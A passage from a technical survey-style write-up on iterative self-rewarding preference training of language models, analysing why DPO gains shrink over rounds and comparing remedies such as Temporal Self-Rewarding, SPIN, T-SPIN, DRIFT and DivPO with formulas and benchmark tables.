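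There is also evidence that the gradients of two answers to the same prompt overlap. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the probability of the rejected ones to nearly the same level. DPO subtracts one gradient from the other, which removes much of what they share. This is usually desirable, because the shared part carries no information about which answer is better.

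### Whether the optimizer makes up for a small gradient

Even if the gradient did shrink, training might not slow down, because AdamW, a variant of the optimizer Adam, rescales its updates. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use it for their self-rewarding runs. Roughly, its average step is

$$
\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+v}},
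$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ the average gradient over recent batches and $v$ its variance between batches. If every gradient becomes nine times smaller, $m$ falls by a factor of 9 and $v$ by a factor of 81, so the step stays the same.

The optimizer cannot compensate for gradients that become less consistent between batches. Suppose the noise between batches has a standard deviation ten times the average gradient. The average step is then about $0.1\eta$. If the average gradient falls ninefold while the noise stays the same, the average step also falls almost ninefold, to about $0.011\eta$. This would happen if pairs kept producing gradients of ordinary size that increasingly reflected word choice or grading errors.

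Uneven shrinkage is also a problem, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They studied policy gradient methods, which sample answers and adjust each one's probability according to the size of its reward. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$, they proved that

$$
\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3},
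$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. If all the likely answers to a prompt earn about the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt, even if the answers are all bad. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so these prompts still count for very little next to the others. The experiments used Adam and ran into the problem anyway, and a higher learning rate was not an adequate fix.

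*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory from gradient size to training time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly sampled answers. If every reward gap shrinks ninefold, the variance falls 81-fold and this lower bound on training time rises by a factor of about 4.3.

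Their experiments show that reward variance can matter more than accuracy. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models, including one that ranked every pair correctly but gave all answers similar rewards. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the less accurate reward models, and training with it raised the true reward more slowly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers.

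This result does not apply directly to self-rewarding training, because DPO uses only the order of the scores. The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed rewards would have produced the same preference pairs as the true reward. DPO can still suffer when the answers are close in real quality. Even a correctly chosen answer is then only slightly better than the rejected one, and a noisy judge is more likely to get the order wrong.

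### How far apart the best and worst answers should be

A simple model shows what has to happen for the quality gap to shrink. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected gap between the best and worst of $K$ answers is then

$$
d_K\,s,\qquad d_4\approx 2.06,\quad d_7\approx 2.70.
$$

Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, and Wang and colleagues sampled seven. If $s$ is one point on the grading scale, the expected gap is 2.06 points for four answers and 2.70 for seven.

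The mean score does not appear in the formula, so if a round of training makes every answer one point better, the gap between the best and worst stays the same. The gap shrinks only if the worst answers improve faster than the best ones. For it to shrink ninefold with seven answers, $s$ would have to fall from 1 point to 0.11, leaving a gap of 0.30.

Sampling more answers is an inefficient way to compensate, because offsetting even a halving of $s$ would take between 150 and 200 answers per prompt instead of seven.

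The ninefold drop that Wang and colleagues measured need not mean that the spread in answer quality, $s$, fell ninefold. The model chose the best and worst answers using its own scores, and GPT-4o-mini only graded those choices. If the model's scores and real quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the expected quality gap is $\rho\,d_K\,s$. If $s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.2, the gap falls ninefold, from 1.46 to 0.16. The narrower spread accounts for a factor of three, and the rest comes from the model getting worse at telling good answers from bad.

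The grading scale may also exaggerate the drop. GPT-4o-mini graded answers with the five-point prompt, so no answer can score higher than 5. Once most answers earn a 4 or 5, the grades may no longer reflect real differences between them.

### Evidence that answers become less varied

The spread in quality might narrow because the answers become less varied. Wang and colleagues give this explanation and cite earlier work, including a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that answers became less diverse after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

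*Progress or Regress?* (2024) provides more direct evidence by measuring the diversity of answers over repeated rounds of training. The researchers counted distinct word sequences, compared answers by the similarity of their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), and, for mathematics, counted the different equations in the solutions. Diversity fell steadily under all three training methods they tried, among both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative DPO kept slightly more diversity of meaning than repeated supervised fine-tuning did.

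*DIVE* (2025) compares ordinary iterative self-improvement with a version designed to preserve diversity. The ordinary version produced less varied answers by six measures, and the difference grew with each round. This comparison alone does not show whether the ordinary version lost diversity or the other version gained it.

DPO does not always make answers less varied. In *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), the first DPO step barely raised the chance that a single solution from Flan-T5-Large was correct but considerably raised the chance that at least one of ten was. The researchers took this as a sign of both quality and variety. This result covers only one round, however, and the loss of diversity in *Progress or Regress?* built up over several.

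*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait planted in Qwen3 4B Instruct would grow stronger over repeated cycles of DPO, with rejected answers that always came from the initial model. Where the trait did grow stronger, the answers seemed to become less predictable instead of settling into a single pattern, though the sentences also became very short. Loss of variety may therefore depend on where the rejected answers come from, but an experiment on a planted trait is weak evidence about ordinary helpfulness.

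Variety in wording is also different from variety in quality. A model could phrase its answers in ten equally good ways, or repeat one phrasing with an occasional serious mistake. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, answers became more similar as the grade gap shrank, but four rounds with one model are not enough to tell whether the similarity caused the smaller gap.

### Learning continued, and the pairs did not run out

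The strongest evidence against a collapse comes from the same Llama 3.1 8B run, in which the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose every round even as the grade gap shrank ninefold. The win rate rose by 5.0 points in the first round and 2.6 in the last. If gains were proportional to the gap, the last round would have added only about 0.6. The comparison is rough, because the standard error of a single win rate near 20% is about 1.4 points, but the gains clearly did not shrink in proportion to the gap. The model can still learn from a correctly labeled pair with a small gap.

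Another possible sign of convergence would be a growing number of ties, which would leave fewer pairs to train on. Zhou and colleagues report how many pairs two versions of Mistral 7B produced over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, with four answers per prompt:

| Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | Preference pairs | – | 3,696 | 3,588 | 3,646 |
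| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Preference pairs | – | 3,075 | 2,957 | 3,168 |
| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 |

The number of pairs hardly changed for either model, so a shortage of pairs cannot explain why both had their best length-controlled win rate after round one and then lost most of the gain. For the first model, the share of prompts that yielded a pair stayed between 72% and 74%, based on the 5,000 prompts per round given in the paper's appendix, or between 90% and 92%, based on the 4,000 given in its main text.

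The quality of the labels might help explain why training levels off. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the models judge answers on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Leaving out ties, the first model picked the better answer about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the Instruct model did so about 60% of the time. Random errors also give equally good answers different grades, so a judge can keep supplying thousands of pairs even when the answers no longer differ in quality.

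## Taking rejected answers from an older model and chosen ones from a newer one

If a single model's best and worst answers become too alike, one remedy is to take them from different models. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, Wang and colleagues take rejected answers from the model before round one, and chosen answers partly from a temporary model one training run ahead. This beats ordinary self-rewarding training on nearly every chat score they report, often by a wide margin, but the gains still shrink quickly between rounds. Such pairs also train the model to differ from its earlier version in ways that may be unrelated to quality.

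### The two phases

Each round uses three models. The initial model has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The current model is the one the round starts with, and the future model exists only within the round.

1. The current and initial models each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's highest-scored answer becomes the chosen one. The initial model's lowest-scored answer becomes the rejected one, unless the current model wrote an answer with an equal or lower score, which then takes its place.
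3. DPO on these pairs turns a copy of the current model into the future model.
4. The future model writes seven answers to each of the same prompts, and the current model grades them.
5. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer from step 2, it replaces that answer. The rejected answer stays the same.
6. DPO starts again from the current model, this time on the upgraded pairs. The resulting model starts the next round, and the future model is no longer needed.

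Both phases drop a pair if the chosen answer doesn't score higher than the rejected one.

In round one, the current model is the initial model, so there is no older model to supply rejected answers. The rejected answer is the worst of fourteen answers from one model instead of the worst of seven. If quality follows a normal distribution, this widens the expected gap between the best and worst answers by about 13%. Any larger benefit from old answers has to come in later rounds.

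### One prompt through both phases

Suppose the prompt in round two is "Why does my bicycle squeak when I pedal?" and the current model gives each answer one whole-number grade. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model that writes the answers | Seven scores from the current model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Initial | 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 1 |
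| Future | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 5 | 3 |

Ordinary self-rewarding training would use only the first row and pair the answer that scored 4 with one that scored 3. Both answers might recommend cleaning and oiling the chain, with the lower-scoring one a little less organized. Chance variation in the grading could easily have reversed their scores.

In phase one, the chosen answer still scores 4, but the rejected one is now the initial model's advice to ride more slowly, which scores 1. In phase two, an answer from the future model replaces the chosen one. It scores 5 because it also explains how to tell a dry chain from a worn pedal bearing, so the final pair scores 5 and 1.

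If the current model had already written an answer that scored 5, the future model could not have scored higher, because 5 is the maximum. If the initial model's worst answer had scored 3, the rejected answer would have come from the current model, as in ordinary training. The method therefore has less effect on prompts that the current model already answers very well or that the initial model never answered badly.

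### Reported results

The table compares ordinary self-rewarding training after four rounds with Temporal Self-Rewarding after one and two.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary, round 4 | Temporal, round 1 | Temporal, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval win rate | 19.69 | 19.07 | 29.44 |
| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 19.92 | 20.48 | 27.94 |
| | Arena-Hard | 8.8 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
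| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval win rate | 18.14 | 24.78 | 35.90 |
| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 21.53 | 27.85 | 34.01 |
| | Arena-Hard | 21.5 | 27.2 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval win rate | 27.58 | 32.05 | 35.16 |
| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 25.48 | 32.11 | 30.58 |
| | Arena-Hard | 12.8 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval win rate | 32.91 | 23.11 | 33.66 |
| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 35.57 | 30.33 | 38.70 |
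| | Arena-Hard | 38.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval win rate | 3.42 | 5.71 | 8.20 |
| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 3.37 | 4.79 | 3.41 |
| | Arena-Hard | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, the differences are far too large to be measurement error. The 8B Llama model also beats the best Arena-Hard score of its ordinary run, 9.4 after round three. The 70B model gains little. Its leads of 0.75 points in ordinary win rate and 1.2 on Arena-Hard could both be chance, though its length-controlled lead is larger, at 3.1 points. Its ordinary run also had the largest Arena-Hard gain of the five models in round four, so it probably needed a remedy least.

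On tests with known answers, Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly more with this method than with ordinary training. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 0.563, compared with 0.550, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was 0.544, compared with 0.519.

The 8B model's length-controlled win rate after round one is 20.48% in the main results but 24.08% in the ablation table, which compares versions of the method with parts removed. The lower figure appears in three tables and is probably correct. The second-round gain is 7.5 points using the lower figure and 3.9 using the higher one.

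### Most of the gain comes from old rejected answers

Wang and colleagues also ran the method without the future model, so the only change from ordinary training was that the rejected answers came from an older model. The last column gives the total number of answers sampled per prompt across all rounds.

| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Length-controlled win rate by round | Final win rate | DPO runs | Answers sampled |
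|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.29, 17.00, 17.54, 19.92 | 19.69 | 4 | 28 |
| Old rejected answers only | 14.35, 20.96, 24.75, 25.73 | 29.06 | 4 | 56 |
| Full method | 20.48, 27.94 | 29.44 | 4 | 42 |

The timing of the gains supports their explanation. Using old rejected answers adds only 1.1 points in round one, when the old model and the current model are the same. The lead over ordinary training then grows to 4.0 points in round two and 7.2 in round three. If the benefit came only from sampling more answers, it should have been large from the start.

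With the same number of DPO runs, using the future model adds 0.4 points to the ordinary win rate and 2.2 to the length-controlled one. The full method achieves in two rounds what using old rejected answers alone achieves in four. But each of those two rounds takes two DPO runs, and one of the runs contributes only through the answers that the future model writes.

The experiment has no run with the future model alone, so it can't show whether improving the chosen answers would help without also taking rejected answers from the older model. It also has no run in which the current model writes fourteen answers instead of seven.

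### What the equal-compute claim leaves out

Wang and colleagues say that their method uses the same computational resources as ordinary self-rewarding training because it runs for half as many rounds. The number of DPO runs is the same, but the full method samples and grades 21 answers per prompt in each round, compared with seven in ordinary training, so it samples and grades 50% more answers over the whole experiment.

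The paper gives the size of a round as 5,000 prompts in one place and as a fifth of 20,000, or 4,000, in another. With 4,000 prompts per round, the full method samples 168,000 answers, 50% more than the ordinary method's 112,000. Total computation also depends on the length of the answers and the grader's written justifications, so the difference there could be larger or smaller than 50%.

On the other hand, the full method needs only half as many different prompts, which helps when good prompts are scarce. A fairer test would give ordinary training the extra answers, compare the methods at equal total compute, and separately report results for equal numbers of prompts.

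### The gains still shrink

Two rounds are too few to show that Temporal Self-Rewarding ends saturation, and the available scores suggest that it doesn't. Across the five models, it raises the length-controlled win rate by an average of 11.9 points in round one and 3.8 in round two, with two DPO runs in each round. In ordinary training, the first two DPO runs add 7.6 points and the next two add 2.4. The gains are larger with Temporal Self-Rewarding, but in both cases the second pair of runs adds about a third as much as the first.

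The longer run with old rejected answers alone also slows down. Its successive length-controlled gains are 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points, and its lead over ordinary training narrows from 7.2 points in round three to 5.8 in round four. Its Arena-Hard score rises from 11.4 to 13.4 in the last round, so the model may still be improving, but the run doesn't show that this method avoids a plateau.

Longer answers explain some of the improvement. After two rounds, the 8B model's AlpacaEval answers average 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of ordinary training and 1,324 before preference training. Correcting for length reduces the lead only from 9.75 points to 8.0.

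The gains are less clear in the second round. Wang and colleagues report seven runs of their method, one for each of the five models and two more with Llama 3.1 8B in which an outside judge, Auto-J, graded the answers. The ordinary win rate rises in round two of all seven runs, but the length-controlled win rate falls in four. Three of those drops are small, but with the 13B version of Auto-J, the length-controlled rate falls from 26.61% to 19.87% while the ordinary one rises from 31.30% to 35.40%. This suggests that much of that model's apparent improvement is due to length. Its Arena-Hard score rises from 14.7 to 22.4 in the same round, so its answers may have improved on harder questions, but the paper reports that score without a length correction.

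### Whether it helps to reject text the model no longer writes

Wang and colleagues argue that old rejected answers keep the DPO gradient strong because both the current model and the model in training can easily give them a very low probability. That low probability could also make them poor training data. For example, if the model has stopped writing one-line answers, making them even less probable will hardly change what it writes.

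DPO can nevertheless reduce its loss this way. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm in the loss amplifies the effect of the rejected answer, which can then dominate training. Differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities gives

$$
\frac{\left|\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right|}{\left|\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right|}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.
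$$

If the rejected answer is a thousand times less probable than the chosen one, the loss is a thousand times more sensitive to a given change in its probability. This ratio overstates the imbalance, because training changes probabilities only indirectly, through the parameters, but the model can still reduce the loss just by making the rejected answer less probable. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of each token in a 300-token rejected answer by 0.1, the answer's log-ratio falls by 30. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 3 and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.05, even if the chosen answer has not become any more probable. The pair then has little further effect on training. *Rethinking DPO* also reports that when the probabilities of both answers fall, the lost probability moves to answers outside the training data.

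How far this applies to Temporal Self-Rewarding depends on how different the old and new models are. Researchers call answers "on-policy" when they come from the model being trained and "off-policy" when they come from elsewhere. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also counts answers from the fine-tuned starting model as on-policy, and by that definition Temporal Self-Rewarding uses no off-policy answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) compared models' own answers with ready-made ones from UltraFeedback on 2,000 prompts. The models gave their own answers the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. Answers from an earlier version of a model should be much closer to its current answers than the UltraFeedback ones were, at least after one or two rounds.

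The ablation suggests that the older model's answers are close enough to the newer model's to be useful, since their benefit grew through round three. The benefit declined in round four, as expected if the older answers were becoming too easy to reject, but a single run cannot rule out other causes.

### Old rejected answers also push the model away from its past

A pair with answers from two models shows DPO more than which answer is better. It also shows which answer is newer. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues derive the model that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$:

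$$
\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).
$$

Suppose the chosen answers were ungraded random samples from the current model, and the rejected ones were ungraded random samples from the initial model. If the current model is twice as likely as the initial model to write an answer, that answer has a ratio of 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies its probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, relative to an answer that both models are equally likely to write. A short DPO run stops far short of this optimum, but it moves the model in that direction whether or not the current model is better than the initial one.

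In ordinary self-rewarding training, the same model writes both answers, so only the judge's choice distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, the difference between the models also affects the pairs.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) arrives at the same relation from the other direction, by asking which distribution of rejected answers would lead DPO to a given target model $\pi^*$. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, the ideal distribution is

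$$
\pi_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.
$$

This distribution lies on the opposite side of the reference model from the target. An older model is therefore a good source of rejected answers if the model should keep changing in the direction it has been changing. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would stop working if ordinary self-rewarding training brought no improvement at all. The 3B model comes close to this case. After two rounds, its length-controlled win rate had risen only from 2.99% to 3.41%, while its ordinary win rate had risen from 2.86% to 8.20%, so the method may mostly have made its answers longer.

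*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* is a more direct test, because its DPO experiments on planted traits use no judge to pick the preferred answer. In each pair, the chosen answer comes from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, before any trait training. The researchers planted each trait with 100 examples and used 40 to 160 pairs in every later cycle. GPT-4o-mini then scored how strongly the answers to 12 test prompts expressed the trait.

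| Trait | Result when each cycle continued from the last model |
|---|---|
| "Bliss", a mystical and effusive tone | Strong amplification |
| "Lucky", superstitious optimism | Amplification in most settings, sometimes to an extreme |
| Misanthropy | Moderate amplification |
| Misalignment, trained in through risky financial advice | Very little amplification |

The "lucky" trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, so they don't need to come from a fixed initial model. The chosen answers only have to express the trait more strongly than the rejected ones. But when every cycle restarted training from the initial model, the traits mostly stayed at the same level. The one exception used a constant learning rate and many more pairs per cycle, and growth stopped after the second cycle.

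Temporal Self-Rewarding starts each round of training from the latest model, as did the runs where traits grew. Its judge could prevent such growth by giving low scores to answers with an unwanted trait, but it can't prevent a habit that it scores highly or fails to detect, such as writing longer answers. Restarting from the initial model each round would be a simple safeguard to test, though it might lose some of the accumulated improvement.

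### Fixed chosen answers and the limits of SPIN

Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. This seems to conflict with the ablation by Wang and colleagues, where most of the improvement came from the rejected answers. But Pan and colleagues also note that DPO has nothing to learn from when the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly the same, which is the problem Temporal Self-Rewarding is meant to fix. Once the two distributions are clearly different, making the rejected answers worse may add little.

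SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, keeps the chosen answers fixed instead. Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for cases where a dataset already contains good answers. Each round, the model writes a new answer to every prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the dataset's answer. The method needs no judge, but the quality of the dataset's answers limits how much the model can improve. Pan and colleagues show that a simplified version of this setup amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

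SPIN does poorly in the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments. Llama 3.1 8B starts with a length-controlled win rate of 8.73%, and over four rounds of SPIN it scores 5.63%, 7.09%, 4.97% and 8.93%. Its Arena-Hard score stays below the starting model's in every round. Using the worst of several answers as the rejected one makes the comparison with self-rewarding training fairer, but raises the final length-controlled win rate only to 9.82%. The starting model had already trained on 5,000 answers from the same collection, so it may have had little left to learn from more of them.

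In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues try to keep SPIN going with old answers. Their method, T-SPIN, uses an answer $y$ from the dataset, an answer $y'$ from the current model and an answer $y_0$ from the initial model. For each prompt, the loss is

$$
\ell\big(c(y)-c(y')\big)+b\,\ell\big(c(y')-c(y_0)\big),\qquad c(y)=\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),
$$

where $\ell$ is a decreasing function such as $-\log\sigma$, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are positive constants. The current model's answer is thus the loser in one comparison and the winner in the other. Even when it becomes as good as the dataset's answer, the comparison with the initial model's answer remains.

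They argue that SPIN becomes unstable when the dataset's answer and the model's answer are identical, because the loss is then constant and every model minimizes it. That holds for two identical texts, but if the answers are independent samples from the same distribution, the average SPIN loss is lowest when the model stays at its reference, because $\ell$ is convex. SPIN should then stop learning, apart from noise in the samples, but the loss would not make the model drift.

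In tests on Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B, T-SPIN performed better than SPIN and was steadier from round to round. T-SPIN also removes the reference model from the loss, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added term. The term has the same weakness as other pairings of old and new answers, because nothing checks that the newer answer is better.

### Complaints from users as rejected answers

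*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its rejected answers from real conversations in which the user was dissatisfied. The conversations come from WildFeedback, a dataset of conversations between people and ChatGPT in which GPT-4 labeled signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. About 12% of the 88,920 conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction, so bad answers were easier to find than good ones.

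In DRIFT, the model first trains on 491 pairs in which ChatGPT's revised answer satisfied a user who had complained. Then, in each round, it writes a new answer to every prompt that led to a complaint. In the main version, it sees the complaint and an instruction to improve as it writes. The new answer becomes the chosen one, and ChatGPT's original answer becomes the rejected one. DRIFT isn't strictly self-rewarding training, because the model never scores anything. The method relies on the assumption that the model's new answer is better than ChatGPT's original.

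The table shows Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's scores on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. The model scored 48.66 before this training and 49.11 after training on the first 491 pairs. In the iterative DPO runs, the model wrote both answers, one when given the complaint and one without it.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 42.86 | 37.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 46.31 | 46.17 |
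| DRIFT | 50.61 | 51.69 |

Seeing the complaint doesn't explain DRIFT's advantage. When the model saw only the original prompt, DRIFT still scored 50.77 and 51.04, ahead of iterative DPO, which also improved, to 49.44 and 49.66. Qwen wrote none of the rejected answers, so answers from outside the model can be useful as rejected examples. The complaints may help by identifying answers that failed in ways a person noticed.

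In a longer run, DRIFT's score peaked at 52.47 in round four and fell to 51.22 in round five, while SPIN and iterative DPO peaked after round one. This is the best evidence that fixed rejected answers can delay a decline, but there is little sign that they keep a model improving. Across the eight DRIFT runs with two-round results, the second round raised the WildBench score by an average of only 0.1 points. These runs cover Qwen models of two sizes and Gemma 3 12B, and include the run without complaints in view. Gemma's score rose from 60.77 to 61.73 in round one and fell to 60.88 in round two.

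The AlpacaEval results again depend on whether the win rate is adjusted for response length. With all the complaints, two rounds of DRIFT raised the 7B model's ordinary win rate from 42.67% after the first 491 pairs to 46.64%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 42.06% to 42.72%. The 14B model's length-controlled rate rose from 45.78% to 47.46%, then fell to 44.93%.

In the DRIFT paper, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the training signal does not vanish. The proof assumes most of this conclusion, because it takes as given that a fixed share of pairs keep both a substantial DPO weight and, on average, a real difference between the gradients of the two answers. It also covers only the average size of individual gradients, which can still cancel one another. A second theorem, that training improves the model's true quality, assumes that the gradients tend to point toward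 better answers.

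## Other ways to keep the pairs informative

Some other methods have the current model write both answers, rather than taking the rejected one from an older model. Others leave the pairs unchanged and modify the DPO loss. Each method changes a different part of the preference signal, such as the quality gap, the variety of the answers or the DPO weight. In all the experiments on these methods, the labels came from outside the model, through a reward model, a fixed rule or an existing dataset, so the results don't show how the methods would work in a self-rewarding loop.

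### More samples and higher temperatures

Sampling more answers widens the gap between the best and the worst only slowly. If answer quality is normally distributed with spread $s$, as in the earlier model, going from seven answers to sixteen raises the expected gap from $2.70s$ to $3.53s$. If $s$ falls from 1 point to 0.5, the expected gap for seven answers falls from 2.70 points to 1.35, and sampling sixteen raises it only to 1.77. That recovers less than a third of the loss, and the model has to write and grade more than twice as many answers.

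A wider score gap doesn't guarantee better training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with an outside reward model. If scores are normally distributed, going from 5 answers to 200 should widen the expected gap between the best and worst from 2.33 to 5.49 standard deviations. Yet training on those two answers did not work better with more samples. Llama 3 8B Instruct got worse as the number grew, and Mistral 7B Instruct improved slightly before declining.

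When the best answer is paired with the worst, the rejected answer seems to be the problem. From 200 answers to each prompt, Xiao and colleagues selected the best, the worst, and the five closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven answers. In most cases, the pairing that worked best used the answers two standard deviations above and below the mean. It gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual pairing of best and worst. Training on the best and worst answers produced the lowest loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting. Another reason may be that the model hardly ever makes a mistake as bad as the worst of 200 answers, so learning to avoid it changes little.

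In practice, they use the best of all the answers as the chosen one and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. With this rule, sampling more answers improved the model, up to a point. They use the worst of five to approximate the answer two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below. Extra samples therefore seem to help mainly by providing better chosen answers.

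Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, should also make answers more varied. There is little evidence on whether this helps training. Xiao and colleagues sampled all their training answers at a temperature of 0.8. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, tried other temperatures when asking a model for short character descriptions and found that quality fell sharply, but they did not train on those answers. Low quality matters less in a rejected answer than in a chosen one. But if garbled text is what widens the gap between the two, the model mostly learns not to write garbled text, which it seldom does at ordinary temperatures.

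### Keeping only pairs with large gaps

Small score gaps weaken training. When Xiao and colleagues kept the chosen answer at two standard deviations above the mean score but raised the rejected one to one standard deviation above the mean, the length-controlled win rate fell from 48.18% to 34.63%. Still, none of the 21 pairings left a model worse than it was before preference training.

That experiment changed which answers made up a pair but kept all the prompts. A filter on the score gap removes prompts, and it removes far more once the answers converge. Suppose a filter keeps only prompts whose best and worst answers are more than two points apart. With seven answers per prompt and $s=1$, about 79% of prompts pass. With $s=0.5$, only about 7% do, so a round with 5,000 prompts would produce about 350 pairs instead of nearly 4,000. If the scores are noisy, many of the remaining gaps will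 come from grading errors.

Researchers also disagree about which pairs to keep. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) recommends pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the current model, on the grounds that favoring them lowers an upper bound on how slowly DPO converges. Lowering that bound does not prove that training is faster, and training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin may add little. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favors the pairs that are hardest for the model, judged by the gap in implicit reward. This worked better than a method that selects pairs by margin, both for training reward models and for DPO.

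The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the gap in the judge's scores estimates how much better the chosen answer is, while the gap in implicit reward measures how far the model already separates the two answers. The most useful pair may have a large score gap and a small implicit one. A loop with a prompted judge could select such pairs, but DICE and CREAM could not easily do so because they use implicit rewards as the scores.

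### Choosing answers for diversity

Lanchantin and colleagues try to stop the answers from becoming alike in the first place. Their method, DivPO, samples several answers to a prompt, gives each a score $s_i$ and forms two pools:

$$
\text{top: } s_i\ge s_{\max}-\rho\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min}),\qquad \text{bottom: } s_i\le s_{\min}+\rho\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min}).
$$

The chosen answer is the most unusual one in the top pool, and the rejected answer is the most typical one in the bottom pool. In the simplest version, an answer is unusual if the model gives it a low probability. Other versions measure how common its words are or ask a language model to judge how unusual it is. The pair is just the best and worst answers when $\rho=0$, and every answer belongs to a pool when $\rho=0.5$.

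Suppose the scores for the tablecloth question run from 1 to 5 and $\rho=0.25$, so the top pool starts at 4 and the bottom pool ends at 2. If the top pool has several answers about ironing and one about freezing the wax, DivPO will probably choose the one about freezing. From the bottom pool, it rejects the answer the model is most likely to write. Making a common bad answer less probable directly changes the model's output, but doing the same to old rejected answers may not.

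The pair's score gap may shrink as a result, but it remains at least $1-2\rho$ times the full gap. This lower bound is 60% of the full gap for $\rho=0.2$ and zero for $\rho=0.5$.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10,000 prompts from real conversations, 32 answers per prompt and an outside reward model. They measured variety by sampling 32 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and counting distinct words.

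| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Distinct words | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.56 | 25.19 | 1,393 | 2,643 |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.30 | 38.83 | 995 | 1,915 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.1$ | 42.68 | 41.99 | 1,181 | 1,978 |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.2$ | 44.07 | 39.66 | 1,178 | 1,835 |
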